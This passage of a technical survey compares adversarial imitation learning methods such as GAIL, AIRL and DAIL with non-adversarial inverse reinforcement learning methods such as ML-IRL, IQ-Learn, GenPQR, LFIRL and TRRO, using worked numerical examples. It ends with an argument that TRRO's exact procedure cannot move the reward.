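Many systems slow this change with a replay buffer, which adds data from earlier policies to the discriminator's training, but the reward then lags behind the current policy. Suppose half the buffer comes from a learner that picked L 50% of the time and half from the current one, which picks it 90% of the time. The discriminator then compares the expert with an average learner at 70%, and its log-odds favour L by 0.539. This reward pushes the current learner to pick L more, even though it already picks L more often than the expert. The buffer smooths the signal well only if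 the policy changes slowly compared with the buffer's turnover.

Freezing the discriminator keeps the reward from changing during training. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe D2-Imitation, which trains its discriminator once, on expert and random transitions, and then gives a reward of 1 to transitions that look like the expert's and 0 to the rest. This is easier to train, but the reward stays the same even after the learner matches the expert, so the learner can overshoot. For L and R, a discriminator trained against random choices scores L above 0.5 and R below it. With a threshold of 0.5, L would earn 1 and R would earn 0, so the learner would always pick L.

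With many agents, an agent's reward can also change for reasons that have little to do with that agent. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated traffic in which one learned policy drives every car. If two neighbouring cars collide, the discriminator gives a low score to a third car that is driving realistically, because such collisions are rare in the expert data. The number of these irrelevant interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours. *DecompGAIL* split the discriminator into one part that compares each car with the map and another that compares it with each neighbour separately. Realism scores then varied less during training and reached a higher level than with a shared, undivided discriminator.

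### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The sign of the reward can matter more than what the discriminator has learned. In the earlier example, L leads from A to B, where one more action ends the episode, while R ends it at once. If the learner already matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and GAIL gives every action a reward of 0.693. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.693 + 0.9 × 0.693 = 1.317 through B and 0.693 for R, so the learner has an incentive to pick L more often than the expert does. If the reward is ln D instead, every action has a reward of −0.693, and R becomes the better choice.

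When the learner's visit distribution matches the expert's, AIRL's log-odds are zero and favour neither path. Before then, the learner's average log-odds are negative, because they equal minus a measure of the distance between the two distributions. So AIRL, too, can make ending the episode early attractive.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (Kostrikov and colleagues) corrects the bias by treating the end of an episode as a state that continues and has its own learned reward. If that state also gives a reward of 0.693 per step, both paths in the example total 6.93. Giving all episodes the same length also removes the bias. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated locomotion in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, with 1,000 steps per episode, and AIRL's reward did slightly better than GAIL's. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, fixed lengths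 made performance much worse, so they let episodes end naturally. AIRL's reward then did poorly, probably because its mostly negative values encouraged the agent to lose quickly. Which reward looks best therefore depends on how the benchmark ends its episodes.

### Which stabilisers work?

By 2021 researchers had proposed enough remedies that Manu Orsini and colleagues ran a large comparison. They built more than 50 design choices into one adversarial imitation framework and trained over 500,000 agents. Many results confirmed common practice, but some contradicted earlier work. They also found that demonstrations from trained agents were a poor substitute for human ones, so tests that use only artificial demonstrations may favour algorithms that do badly with human data. This limitation applies to much of the later evidence, since Luo, Wang, Chirra and their colleagues all used trained agents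 as experts.

Gradient penalties are among the most common stabilisers. They penalise the discriminator when its output changes steeply with its input. In the minimal GAN, the discriminator is a straight line with slope y, so penalising the slope damps y, much as entropy damps the learner. In the xy game, subtracting a penalty of y²/2 from the maximising player's objective changes its step to y ← y + 0.1(x − y). After 100 steps, the distance from the solution falls to about 1% of its starting value, whereas without the penalty it grew by 64%. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* proves that such a penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution and the learning rate is small.

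A popular version of the penalty, by Gulrajani and colleagues, pushes the discriminator's slope towards one instead of zero. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey of GAN theory, training with this version does not converge in the minimal example. The discriminator should be flat at the solution, but this penalty keeps pushing its slope towards one. These proofs also assume a generator that only produces data. In imitation learning, the policy's actions change which states it visits next, and Luo and colleagues point out that the GAN results do not apply.

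They therefore designed a "controller" for GAIL, with one term that pulls the discriminator towards 0.5 and another that cancels the entropy term's effect on the policy. They proved that with both terms, training converges if it starts near the solution and only a single step of the environment matters. The policy's term requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find, so the algorithm they ran, C-GAIL, keeps only the discriminator's term. C-GAIL has no convergence guarantee even for a single step, and the entropy term still pushes the policy away from the expert.

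The penalty nevertheless helped in tests on five simulated control tasks. Added to the off-policy version of GAIL, it reduced the range of oscillation about tenfold on the ant and more than threefold on the walker. Added to the original GAIL, it raised the average return on the ant from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert, and cut the standard deviation from 187 to 21. On the other four tasks, GAIL was already close to the expert, and the penalty raised the average return only slightly but made the results more consistent, which was its main benefit there.

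*ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, still uses gradient penalties and replay buffers. Its discriminator evaluates short windows of motion instead of single transitions.

### Changing how the reward uses the discriminator

The remedies above change how the discriminator learns, but one can also change how its output becomes a reward. Wang and colleagues proposed capping GAIL's reward so that an overconfident discriminator cannot produce a spike in reward. A cap of 3, for example, gives the same reward to every action with D above 0.95. The learner can then no longer distinguish good matches from excellent ones, but at that level the difference is often noise.

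Chirra and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to search for a better reward function by combining and modifying existing ones written as code. For each candidate, the system trained a policy and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. It used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The search tested 200 candidates in three hours on one MinAtar game, Space Invaders. DAIL is the method that uses the best function found. The table compares that function with earlier ones, where ℓ is the discriminator's log-odds.

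| Method | Reward | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = −1 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | ln(1 + exp ℓ) | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 2.127 |
| AIRL | ℓ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| GAIL-heuristic | −ln(1 + exp(−ℓ)) | −2.127 | −1.313 | −0.693 | −0.127 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ · exp ℓ | 0.271 | 0.368 | 0 | −14.778 |
| DAIL | 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh ℓ + 1) | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.250 | 0.865 |

On Space Invaders, DAIL brought the learner's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did and raised the return by 12.5%. The search used this game, so the results elsewhere matter more. DAIL clearly beat all the earlier functions on the other two MinAtar games. On locomotion, its mean score was significantly higher, although its median was slightly below AIRL's.

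Chirra and colleagues attribute DAIL's gains to the rewards it gives at negative log-odds, on the left side of the table. Most of the learner's log-odds during training lay between −1 and 0, and values near −2 came from almost random behaviour. GAIL still gives such behaviour a reward of 0.127, while DAIL gives it almost none. Two simpler functions that also kept the reward between 0 and 1 did worse, so the bounds alone do not explain the gains. But DAIL's reward is always positive, so it keeps the bias towards long episodes. In games where the task is mostly to survive, that bias may account for part of DAIL's lead over AIRL, though not over GAIL, which has the same bias.

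The advantage also depends on the regulariser that keeps the discriminator from fitting too sharply. These are the average scores on the three MinAtar games, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert.

| Regulariser | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

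DAIL scored highest in three of the five rows. GAIL did best with no regulariser, and a gradient penalty lowered its score from 0.85 to 0.73. Changing GAIL's regulariser shifted its score by up to 0.53, more than replacing its reward function did in any row. DAIL has no convergence theory because its reward does not correspond to any of the standard distances between distributions.

### Steady curves and poor play

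These techniques all aim to make training smoother, but smooth training can still produce a useless reward. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. Their precautions included freezing the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's data exceeded 75%. Training was numerically stable, with the discriminator's loss staying near 0.68 and its accuracy between 55% and 60%, but the agent played badly, drifting passively towards the centre of the board. In self-play it scored 0.116 goals per episode, compared with 0.102 for behavioural cloning, and it got its own peg stuck in the goal more often than the cloned agent did.

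A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. This happens when the expert and learner are indistinguishable, but also when the discriminator has learned nothing. A loss near that value, such as 0.68, fits either case, so the loss curve alone can't show whether training has succeeded.

To see what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took expert transitions and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The score fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned to favor staying near the ball, as good players do. But the log-odds varied only between 0.00 and 0.09, so GAIL's usual reward would vary only between 0.693 and 0.739 over the whole range of distances.

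The cause of the poor play is less certain. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL agent could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues caution that the discriminator may have relied on this difference in speed rather than on the play. But a speed threshold alone would have separated the two almost perfectly, so an accuracy below 60% suggests that the discriminator was far from its optimum, perhaps because of the freezing rule. They also evaluated only one trained GAIL policy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about GAIL's limits in such games, but it shows that the loss can be stable near 0.693 while the learner is still far from matching the expert.

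## How do non-adversarial methods avoid the game?

Most non-adversarial methods score each candidate reward by the probability that its soft-optimal policy gives to the expert's recorded actions. A reward that makes those actions more probable explains them better. Because the reward alone determines its soft-optimal policy, these methods can find the best reward by maximizing one function instead of solving a game.

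### The likelihood identity

For a reward r with soft-optimal policy π_r, the score is the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

ℓ(r) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ ln π_r(aₜ | sₜ)]

The transition probabilities also affect how likely a recorded sequence is, but they don't depend on the reward, so they make no difference to the comparison. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, rewrite this score as a difference between the expert's return and the learner's. The proof has four steps:

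1. The soft-optimal policy satisfies ln π_r(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
2. The soft Bellman equation replaces Q with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On average over next states, ln π_r(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).
3. Multiply by γᵗ and add up the steps. The first step contributes γV(s₁) and the second contributes −γV(s₁), and all later values cancel in the same way. Only the value of the starting state remains, so ℓ(r) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E[V(s₀)].
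4. V(s₀) is the soft-optimal policy's expected return from s₀ plus its entropy. Therefore

ℓ(r) = (expert's expected return) − (learner's expected return + learner's entropy)

The right-hand side is the imitation gap minus the learner's entropy. If we count entropy as part of both agents' returns, the right-hand side is the imitation gap minus the expert's entropy, which is constant because the expert's behaviour is fixed.

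Measured this way, the gap is never positive, because the learner's policy is optimal for the current reward and the expert can at most equal it. Raising the likelihood brings the gap up to zero. Chen and colleagues call this minimising the gap, which is correct if they mean its absolute value. The entropy terms are essential. Without them, a reward of zero everywhere would give a gap of zero, since all policies earn the same, even though the learner is choosing actions at random.

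The gradient follows from the same formula. The derivative of V(s), the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is the average derivative of Q(s, a) under the learner's policy. The derivative of Q is the derivative of the immediate reward plus γ times the average derivative of V at the next state. Applying these two rules in turn follows the learner's own path through the environment and adds up the reward derivatives along it:

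∇ℓ = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_learner[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)]

If the reward is a table with one number for each state-action pair, the gradient for a pair is the expert's visit frequency minus the learner's.

At zero reward, the gradient is 0.3 for L and −0.3 for R. A step of size 1 along this gradient is the first update in the dual ascent table. The step raises the probability of L from 0.50 to 0.646, and the log-likelihood from −0.693 to 0.8 ln 0.646 + 0.2 ln 0.354 = −0.557. The highest possible log-likelihood is −0.500, so one step achieves about 70% of the possible improvement.

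For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Zeng and colleagues prove that maximising the likelihood is the dual of the maximum-entropy problem. Dual ascent thus raises the likelihood, even though its objective is not written as a likelihood. In this case the likelihood is concave in the weights, so any point where the gradient vanishes is a global maximum. Gleave and Toyer derive the algorithm from duality, and again in a way that also covers non-linear rewards.

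A step in a good direction can still lower the log-likelihood if it is too large. If the first step had size 10, the rewards would be 3 and −3, the learner would pick L 99.8% of the time, and the log-likelihood would fall to −1.202. Chen and colleagues' trust region method, TRRO, limits the size of the reward step for this reason.

### Fitting an explicit reward

Computing the exact gradient still requires the soft-optimal policy, and hence the inner loop. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm, ML-IRL, avoids it by letting the policy lag behind the reward. Each round has three steps:

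1. Compute the current policy's long-run values Q under the current reward.
2. Form a new policy whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q).
3. Take a small reward step, using one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy to estimate the gradient.

For L and R, step 2 gives the soft-optimal policy immediately, because nothing follows the choice. In a longer task, Q reflects the old policy's later choices, so the new policy is better than the old one but not yet soft-optimal. Step 3 then compares the expert with a learner whose policy is slightly wrong.

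Zeng and colleagues bound this lag by showing that each round shrinks the old error in Q, while the latest change in the reward adds some new error:

new error ≤ γ · (old error) + C · (length of the reward step)

Here C is a constant that depends on the reward model and the discount factor. If all steps have the same length, the bound settles at 1/(1 − γ) times the amount one step adds, or 100 times for γ = 0.99. The reward must therefore change slowly compared with the policy. In the experiments, the policy's learning rate was 30 times the reward's, and the policy trained for ten episodes before each reward step.

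The convergence theorem sets the step size to α₀/K^σ, where K is the planned number of rounds and σ is between 0 and 1. The step size stays the same throughout a run, although Chen and colleagues call it decaying. With K = 10,000 and σ = 1/2, every step has size α₀/100. A larger σ makes the steps smaller, so the policy keeps up with the reward better but the reward improves more slowly. At σ = 1/2, the average policy error and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the typical gradient takes about 16 times as many rounds. Chen and colleagues quote the theorem's rate for the policy error as if it applied to the likelihood itself.

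The theorem allows the policy to lag, but it assumes that step 1 computes Q exactly, that the reward model is smooth, and that every policy's state visits settle quickly into a stable pattern. It guarantees convergence to the best reward if the reward model is linear, but with a neural network it guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen at a poor reward. Both guarantees apply to an average over the run, and the likelihood may fall from one round to the next. ML-IRL therefore loses dual ascent's steady improvement, though each round takes less computation. It also needs access to the environment throughout training.

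f-IRL, which Ni and colleagues introduced in 2020, also trains an explicit reward, but judges it by how closely the learner's state visits match the expert's. The "f" stands for a family of measures of the distance between two distributions. Chen and colleagues derive that, for one common member of this family, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, f-IRL's gradient is proportional to that of the likelihood. A single decision shows the connection. If L and R lead to different end states, the visits to those states have the same frequencies as the choices. The divergence for a learner that tosses a coin is then 0.193, which is also how far its log-likelihood of −0.693 falls short of −0.500.

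f-IRL restricts the reward to states, so, like state-only AIRL, it cannot represent a preference for an action as such. ML-IRL can make the same restriction, in which case its gradient needs only the expert's states and not the actions. Zeng and colleagues note that f-IRL's experiments used a single loop for which its inventors gave no convergence guarantee.

### Reading the reward off a value function

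Implicit-reward methods train one function, Q, and calculate everything else from it. The soft Bellman equations give V and the policy, and also the reward:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average of V(s′))

Substituting r_Q into the likelihood identity gives an objective that depends only on Q. Chen and colleagues describe SQIL and IQ-Learn, the two best-known methods of this kind, as optimising regularised versions of this objective.

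Without the regularisation, the values of later states cancel as they did in the proof, and the objective becomes the expert's average discounted Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the log-probability that behavioural cloning maximises. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves this objective unchanged but alters the reward. In the example with A and B, the expert's choices imply that Q is 1.386 higher for L than for R, but they don't determine Q in B. With R worth 0, the formula gives the original reward of 1.386 for L if Q in B is 0. If Q in B is 2, it gives −0.414 for L and 2 for leaving B, which is the shaped reward from before. Only the regulariser or the way the network happens to train can select between these rewards.

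IQ-Learn, by Garg and colleagues (2021), needs no separate reward model and, for discrete actions, no separate policy. Zeng and colleagues object that its Q-function only approximately satisfies the soft Bellman equation, so its recovered reward is inaccurate and depends on the environment's dynamics. They also found its training unstable, and for two of their five tasks they reported the scores from the original IQ-Learn paper instead of their own.

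SQIL, by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, uses a fixed reward. It gives every expert transition a reward of 1 and every learner transition a reward of 0, then runs soft Q-learning. If half the training data comes from the expert and half from the learner, the average reward for an action is the expert's share of the data for that action. This equals the output of GAIL's best discriminator, but SQIL doesn't have to train one. As in GAIL, the rewards for L and R become equal when the learner matches the expert, so entropy pulls the learner away from the expert. The learner settles on choosing L 57% of the time with an entropy weight of 1, and 73% with a weight of 0.1. SQIL is very simple, but it doesn't produce a reward that explains the expert.

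LS-IQ, which Al-Hafez and colleagues published in 2023, concentrates on the regulariser. It penalises the squared reward, averaged over an equal mixture of expert and learner data. For a single decision and a fixed learner, the best reward under this penalty is proportional to

(ρ_E − ρ_π) / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

This stays between −1 and 1, which prevents the extreme values that an overconfident discriminator can produce. When the learner chooses L 50% of the time, it is 0.231 for L and −0.429 for R. Both values shrink towards zero as the learner approaches the expert, so the penalty works against the difference of 1.386 between L and R that the expert's choices imply.

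### Matching features directly

One can also drop the reward model and compare behaviour through features. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature after taking an action in a state and then following the policy. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, a learner that matches all the expert's totals has the same expected return as the expert under every reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

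*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) calls the weights that best separate the expert from the learner the "witness". Its method updates the policy towards the expert's successor features without training a reward to search for these weights. For L and R, suppose one feature counts choices of L and the other counts choices of R. The expert's totals are 0.8 and 0.2, and a coin-tossing learner's are 0.5 and 0.5. The difference is 0.3 and −0.3, the same as the likelihood gradient. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one that points in this direction gives the largest gap, so no adversary has to search for it.

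The method doesn't produce an explicit reward, and the witness disappears once the learner matches the expert. It also needs features rich enough to express the expert's reward. If L and R had identical features, every learner would seem to match the expert perfectly. In general, one can't be sure the features are rich enough without knowing the reward. The method learns the features along with the policy, and the evidence that this works is experimental.

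### Estimating each part once

All the methods so far update a policy or a value function as their estimate of the reward changes. A different approach first estimates how the expert behaves and then calculates a reward from that estimate.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the advantage, ln π_E(a | s), which AIRL's f also recovers. As a reward, it always explains the expert perfectly, with −0.223 for L and −1.609 for R. Every other reward that explains the behaviour is a shaped version of it, so the remaining problem is to choose one. The paper's method, GenPQR, requires the user to specify the average reward in each state. More exactly, the user picks a reference distribution μ over actions and a number g(s) that the average reward under μ must equal. Two equations then determine the reward:

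Q(s, a) = ln π_E(a | s) − g(s) + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from μ)

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, ·) under μ) + g(s)

This Q is the long-run value of actions for an agent that follows μ and receives ln π_E − g as its reward. The first equation is linear in Q, unlike the soft Bellman equation, and standard regression methods can solve it. Estimating π_E is a classification problem. The table applies GenPQR to the example with A and B, where γ is 0.9 and every action except L ends the episode.

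| What the user assumes | Reward for L | Reward for R | Reward for leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and leaving B are each worth 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| L and R average 0, and leaving B is worth 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| R is worth 0 and leaving B is worth 2 | −0.414 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, Q for leaving B is 0 − 2 = −2. Q for L is −0.223 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.023, and Q for R is −1.609. Subtracting Q for R from Q for L gives the reward of −0.414. All three rewards make the expert pick L 80% of the time, so the demonstrations give no evidence for one over another.

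The assumption has to come from knowledge of the task. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to zero. In medicine, records of patients' outcomes under standard care could supply the average reward for each state. Some uses, such as comparing policies, need no assumption. According to GenPQR's theory, every reward in the family gives the same differences in value between policies, provided that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Under ln π_E, for example, always choosing L beats always choosing R by −0.223 − (−1.609) = 1.386, as it does under the original reward.

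GenPQR needs recorded transitions, but no access to the environment. The expert must give every action a positive probability, and because the method takes logarithms of these probabilities, small errors in estimating rare actions can cause large errors in the result. Estimating a probability of 0.001 as 0.002 shifts the result by ln 2 = 0.693, half the difference between L and R. Even a perfect fit is no evidence that the expert was soft-optimal, because every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward.

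Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, take a similar approach for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot hand. They start with a diffusion policy, a model that learns to turn random noise into expert-like actions by removing the noise in small steps. Such a model estimates in which direction, and how steeply, the log-probability of an action increases. For a soft-optimal expert, this gradient is also the gradient of Q with respect to the action, up to a known scale and a correction for the reference policy. Their method, LFIRL, trains each part once:

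1. Fit Q so that its gradients match those of the diffusion policy and expert actions score slightly higher than nearby ones. Then fit V to Q.
2. Estimate the unknown offset of Q and V in each state, and refit V.
3. Fit a reward model to Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

Suppose an expert's steering angle in some state follows a bell curve centred on 2 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. At 3 degrees the gradient of the log-probability is −1, and adding up such gradients across angles gives Q = −(a − 2)²/2 plus an offset. The gradients can't determine the offset because it is the same for every action in the state. LFIRL can't be applied to L and R because there is no gradient between two separate actions.

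The second stage has the same ambiguity that GenPQR leaves to the user. LFIRL resolves it mainly by favouring offsets that make the squared rewards small, with a value of zero wherever an episode has ended. The main part of this rule, applied to the expert's data in the example with A and B, gives rewards of 0.239 for L, −0.954 for R and 0.215 for leaving B. These rewards reproduce the 80% share, but the rule need not recover the true rewards. Here it penalises R heavily and gives a small reward for leaving B, although both were worth 0 in the original.

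LFIRL needs the expert's demonstrations and a second set of recorded trajectories from a simple reference policy, such as one that acts randomly. On the largest maze, it took 1.8 hours including the diffusion policy, compared with 13.3 hours for ML-IRL and 3.1 hours for the next fastest method. Its rewards become less accurate with fewer demonstrations, because the first stage learns only from the neighbourhood of the expert's actions. LFIRL also doesn't output a policy trained on its reward, so getting one requires running reinforcement learning afterwards.

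In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) train a single "energy" function whose gradient removes the noise, and use it to rank actions. Because the gradients come from one function, the rankings can't be circular, with action 1 better than 2, 2 better than 3 and 3 better than 1. The energy ranks actions correctly within a state, but it can't compare actions in different states because each state has an arbitrary offset. If the energy is used as a reward, these offsets can change the best behaviour. In the example with A and B, suppose the recovered function is right in A but 2 too low in B. As a reward, it gives 1.386 for L, 0 for R and −2 for leaving B, and a new soft-optimal agent would pick L only 40% of the time. Ji and colleagues subtract a baseline in each state to remove the offset.

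### What the label means

Chen and colleagues (2025) call maximum-entropy IRL adversarial and Diwan and colleagues do not, partly because they are describing different algorithms. In Chen and colleagues' version, the system finds the best policy for the current reward, then finds the reward that maximises the gap between the expert and that policy. With the learner at 50%, no such reward exists for L and R because the gap can grow without limit. If the reward were capped, it would jump straight to the cap. Dual ascent instead takes only a small step on the reward, which increases the likelihood, so Diwan and colleagues' label fits it better.

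The reward gradient doesn't show whether a method is adversarial, because dual ascent, ML-IRL and the matching game all move the reward by the expert's visits minus the learner's. Methods with a discriminator are a partial exception. Fu and colleagues justified AIRL by arguing that its discriminator follows the likelihood gradient when the policy is optimal for the current reward. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) shows that the two gradients agree in general only once the learner also matches the expert. In the example with L and R, suppose f is zero for both actions and the learner chooses each half the time, which is soft-optimal for that reward. The likelihood gradient is 0.3 for L and −0.3 for R, while the gradient of AIRL's discriminator is −0.067 for L and −0.267 for R. Both raise L's reward relative to R's, by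 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, but AIRL also lowers both rewards because its discriminator requires exp(f) to be a probability.

Arenz and Neumann nevertheless classify AIRL as non-adversarial, using a different criterion: how far the policy can move before the reward becomes invalid. An adversarial learner that minimises the KL divergence from the expert's visits to its own, averaged over its own visits, receives the log ratio of the expert's density to its own as its reward. When the learner picks L 50% of the time, this reward is 0.470 for L and −0.916 for R. A policy that maximised it would always pick L, which would leave the divergence unchanged at 0.223.

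The alternative adds the old policy's log-probability to this reward and maximises the total plus entropy, which penalises moving away from the old policy. The new reward is 0.470 − 0.693 = −0.223 for L and −0.916 − 0.693 = −1.609 for R. The soft-optimal policy then picks L exactly 80% of the time, so the learner matches the expert in one update.

In longer tasks one policy update isn't enough, but the new objective is a lower bound on the true one, the negative divergence, and equals it at the old policy. Any policy that improves this bound therefore also reduces the divergence, however far it is from the old policy. AIRL's objective has this form, because its policy maximises f plus entropy and the best f is the reward just described. Arenz and Neumann conclude that AIRL doesn't need the small policy steps that adversarial convergence proofs require. Their proof assumes a perfect estimate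 of the density ratio, which is a strong assumption, though adversarial proofs usually make it too.

Arenz and Neumann tested the idea with an offline method, O-NAIL. On the half-cheetah task, it worked best with 10,000 policy updates and 1,000 value updates per round, whereas ValueDICE, a closely related adversarial method, worked best with one policy update and five value updates. O-NAIL had to start from a cloned policy because it failed to learn when it started from a random one. If the expert's states and actions don't overlap with the learner's, a thoroughly trained density-ratio estimate has a sharp boundary between them and gives the policy no useful direction. They acknowledge that the two kinds of algorithm are so similar that practical differences are hard to demonstrate.

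The most useful remaining difference is that the likelihood is a fixed function of the reward, so in principle one can reject any update that lowers it. A discriminator's loss cannot be used this way because its meaning changes as the learner changes. But computing the likelihood exactly requires the soft-optimal policy for each new reward, and finding that policy is the inner loop that ML-IRL was designed to avoid. When ML-IRL's policy lags behind the reward, the two again react to each other, as in the damped game over L and R. ML-IRL then avoids the instability of adversarial training only to the extent that the policy keeps up with the reward.

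## What does a limit on the reward step guarantee?

In ML-IRL, a reward step can be so large that it lowers the likelihood of the expert's actions. At NeurIPS 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), which limits how much each update can change the reward. In their theory, this limit ensures that the likelihood never falls from one update to the next. They also built a practical algorithm based on TRRO, called Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO).

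### A surrogate with the policy held still

To avoid an inner loop for every candidate reward, TRRO runs it once, for the current reward, and keeps the resulting policy π_old fixed while it looks for a better reward. Its surrogate is

ℓ_old(r) = (expert's expected return under r) − (π_old's expected return under r + π_old's entropy)

The true objective, the likelihood ℓ(r), has the same form as the surrogate, with the soft-optimal policy for r in place of π_old. At the current reward the two policies are the same, so the surrogate and the likelihood have the same value there. They also have the same gradient. Chen and colleagues infer that a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the likelihood, but this leaves open how small the step must be.

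The surrogate overestimates the true log-likelihood away from the current reward. π_old is not the best response to the new reward, so its return plus entropy is lower than the soft-optimal policy's, and the surrogate subtracts this lower number. For example, when L and R both have reward zero, the learner chooses each with probability 1/2. Raising r(L) by ε and lowering r(R) by ε raises the surrogate by 0.6ε, however large ε is. The true log-likelihood rises at the same rate at first, but it peaks at ε = 0.693 and then falls. At ε = 3 it is 0.509 below its starting value, although the surrogate has risen by 1.8.

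TRRO corrects for this optimism with a penalty. Let ε now be the largest change in the reward at any state-action pair. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives a lower bound on the new likelihood:

ℓ(r_new) ≥ ℓ_old(r_new) − C · ε

C = 2|A| / (1 − γ)² + [(5 − γ)|A|R + (2 + γ − γ²)|A| ln |A|] / (1 − γ)⁴

Here |A| is the number of actions, which must be finite, and R is a limit on the size of any reward.

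Each round of TRRO finds the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, then chooses the new reward that maximises the right-hand side of the inequality. At the old reward, ε is zero, so the right-hand side equals the old likelihood and its maximum is at least that high. The new likelihood is at least as high as this maximum, so it can't be lower than the old one. Methods that repeatedly maximise a lower bound in this way are called minorisation-maximisation (MM) methods.

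The guarantee concerns the likelihood, not the return. A learner that picks L 95% of the time has a log-likelihood of −0.640, and moving to the expert's 80% raises it to −0.500. But if the reward is 1.386 for L and 0 for R, the same change lowers the learner's expected reward from 1.317 to 1.109, because the expert doesn't always take the better action.

### The model for the theorem

TRRO copies its design from TRPO, the policy optimiser that Ho and Ermon used in GAIL. TRPO holds the reward fixed and updates the policy. Its surrogate objective takes actions recorded under the old policy and weights each action's advantage by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This ignores that the new policy also visits different states, so the surrogate is reliable only near the old policy.

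*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves that the surrogate minus a penalty is a lower bound on the new policy's return. The penalty is proportional to the square of the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new policies give to any set of actions. The KL divergence is at least as large as that square, so a penalty on the KL divergence also gives a lower bound, and maximising the penalised surrogate never lowers the return. The practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence, which allows larger updates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced TRPO's successor PPO, adds that TRPO uses a hard limit because it is difficult to find one penalty coefficient that suits different problems, or even a single problem from start to finish.

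Chen and colleagues call TRRO the inverse counterpart of TRPO. The two theorems have the same outline, but TRPO's penalty grows with the square of the change, while TRRO's grows in proportion to the change. If a step shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the gain in the surrogate shrinks about tenfold and a squared penalty shrinks a hundredfold, so a small enough step always has a net gain. A proportional penalty shrinks only about as fast as the gain, so taking a smaller step doesn't help.

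### Why the exact procedure stays where it is

Whether TRRO can make progress therefore depends on which is larger, the gain per unit of ε or the constant C. Chen and colleagues don't make this comparison in the paper, but it follows from their definitions in three steps:

1. When the reward changes, the surrogate changes by the sum of (ρ_E − ρ_old) times the change in reward, over all state-action pairs. The entropy of π_old stays the same.
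2. No reward changes by more than ε, and each occupancy measure adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The surrogate can therefore rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. With two or more actions, the first term of C alone is at least 4/(1 − γ)². The penalty is therefore at least 4ε/(1 − γ)², which is at least twice the largest possible rise.

Any change to the reward thus subtracts more from the lower bound than it can add. The bound is highest at the old reward, so TRRO, carried out exactly, returns the reward it started with. The corollary that the likelihood never falls is still true, but only because the likelihood never changes. For L and R, with γ = 0 and R = 1, C is 16.8, so each unit of ε subtracts 16.8 from the bound and adds 0.6.

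Every reward satisfies the inequality in Theorem 3, so Chen and colleagues' argument that, by continuity, some reward near the old one satisfies it does not show progress. Progress requires a reward whose lower bound exceeds the old likelihood, and no such reward exists. In a footnote, they note that the lower bound may have a local maximum at the old reward, in which case the search has to move farther from it. They describe this as a known limitation of MM algorithms that is outside the paper's scope. But a wider search would not help, because the lower bound has its global maximum at the old reward in every round.

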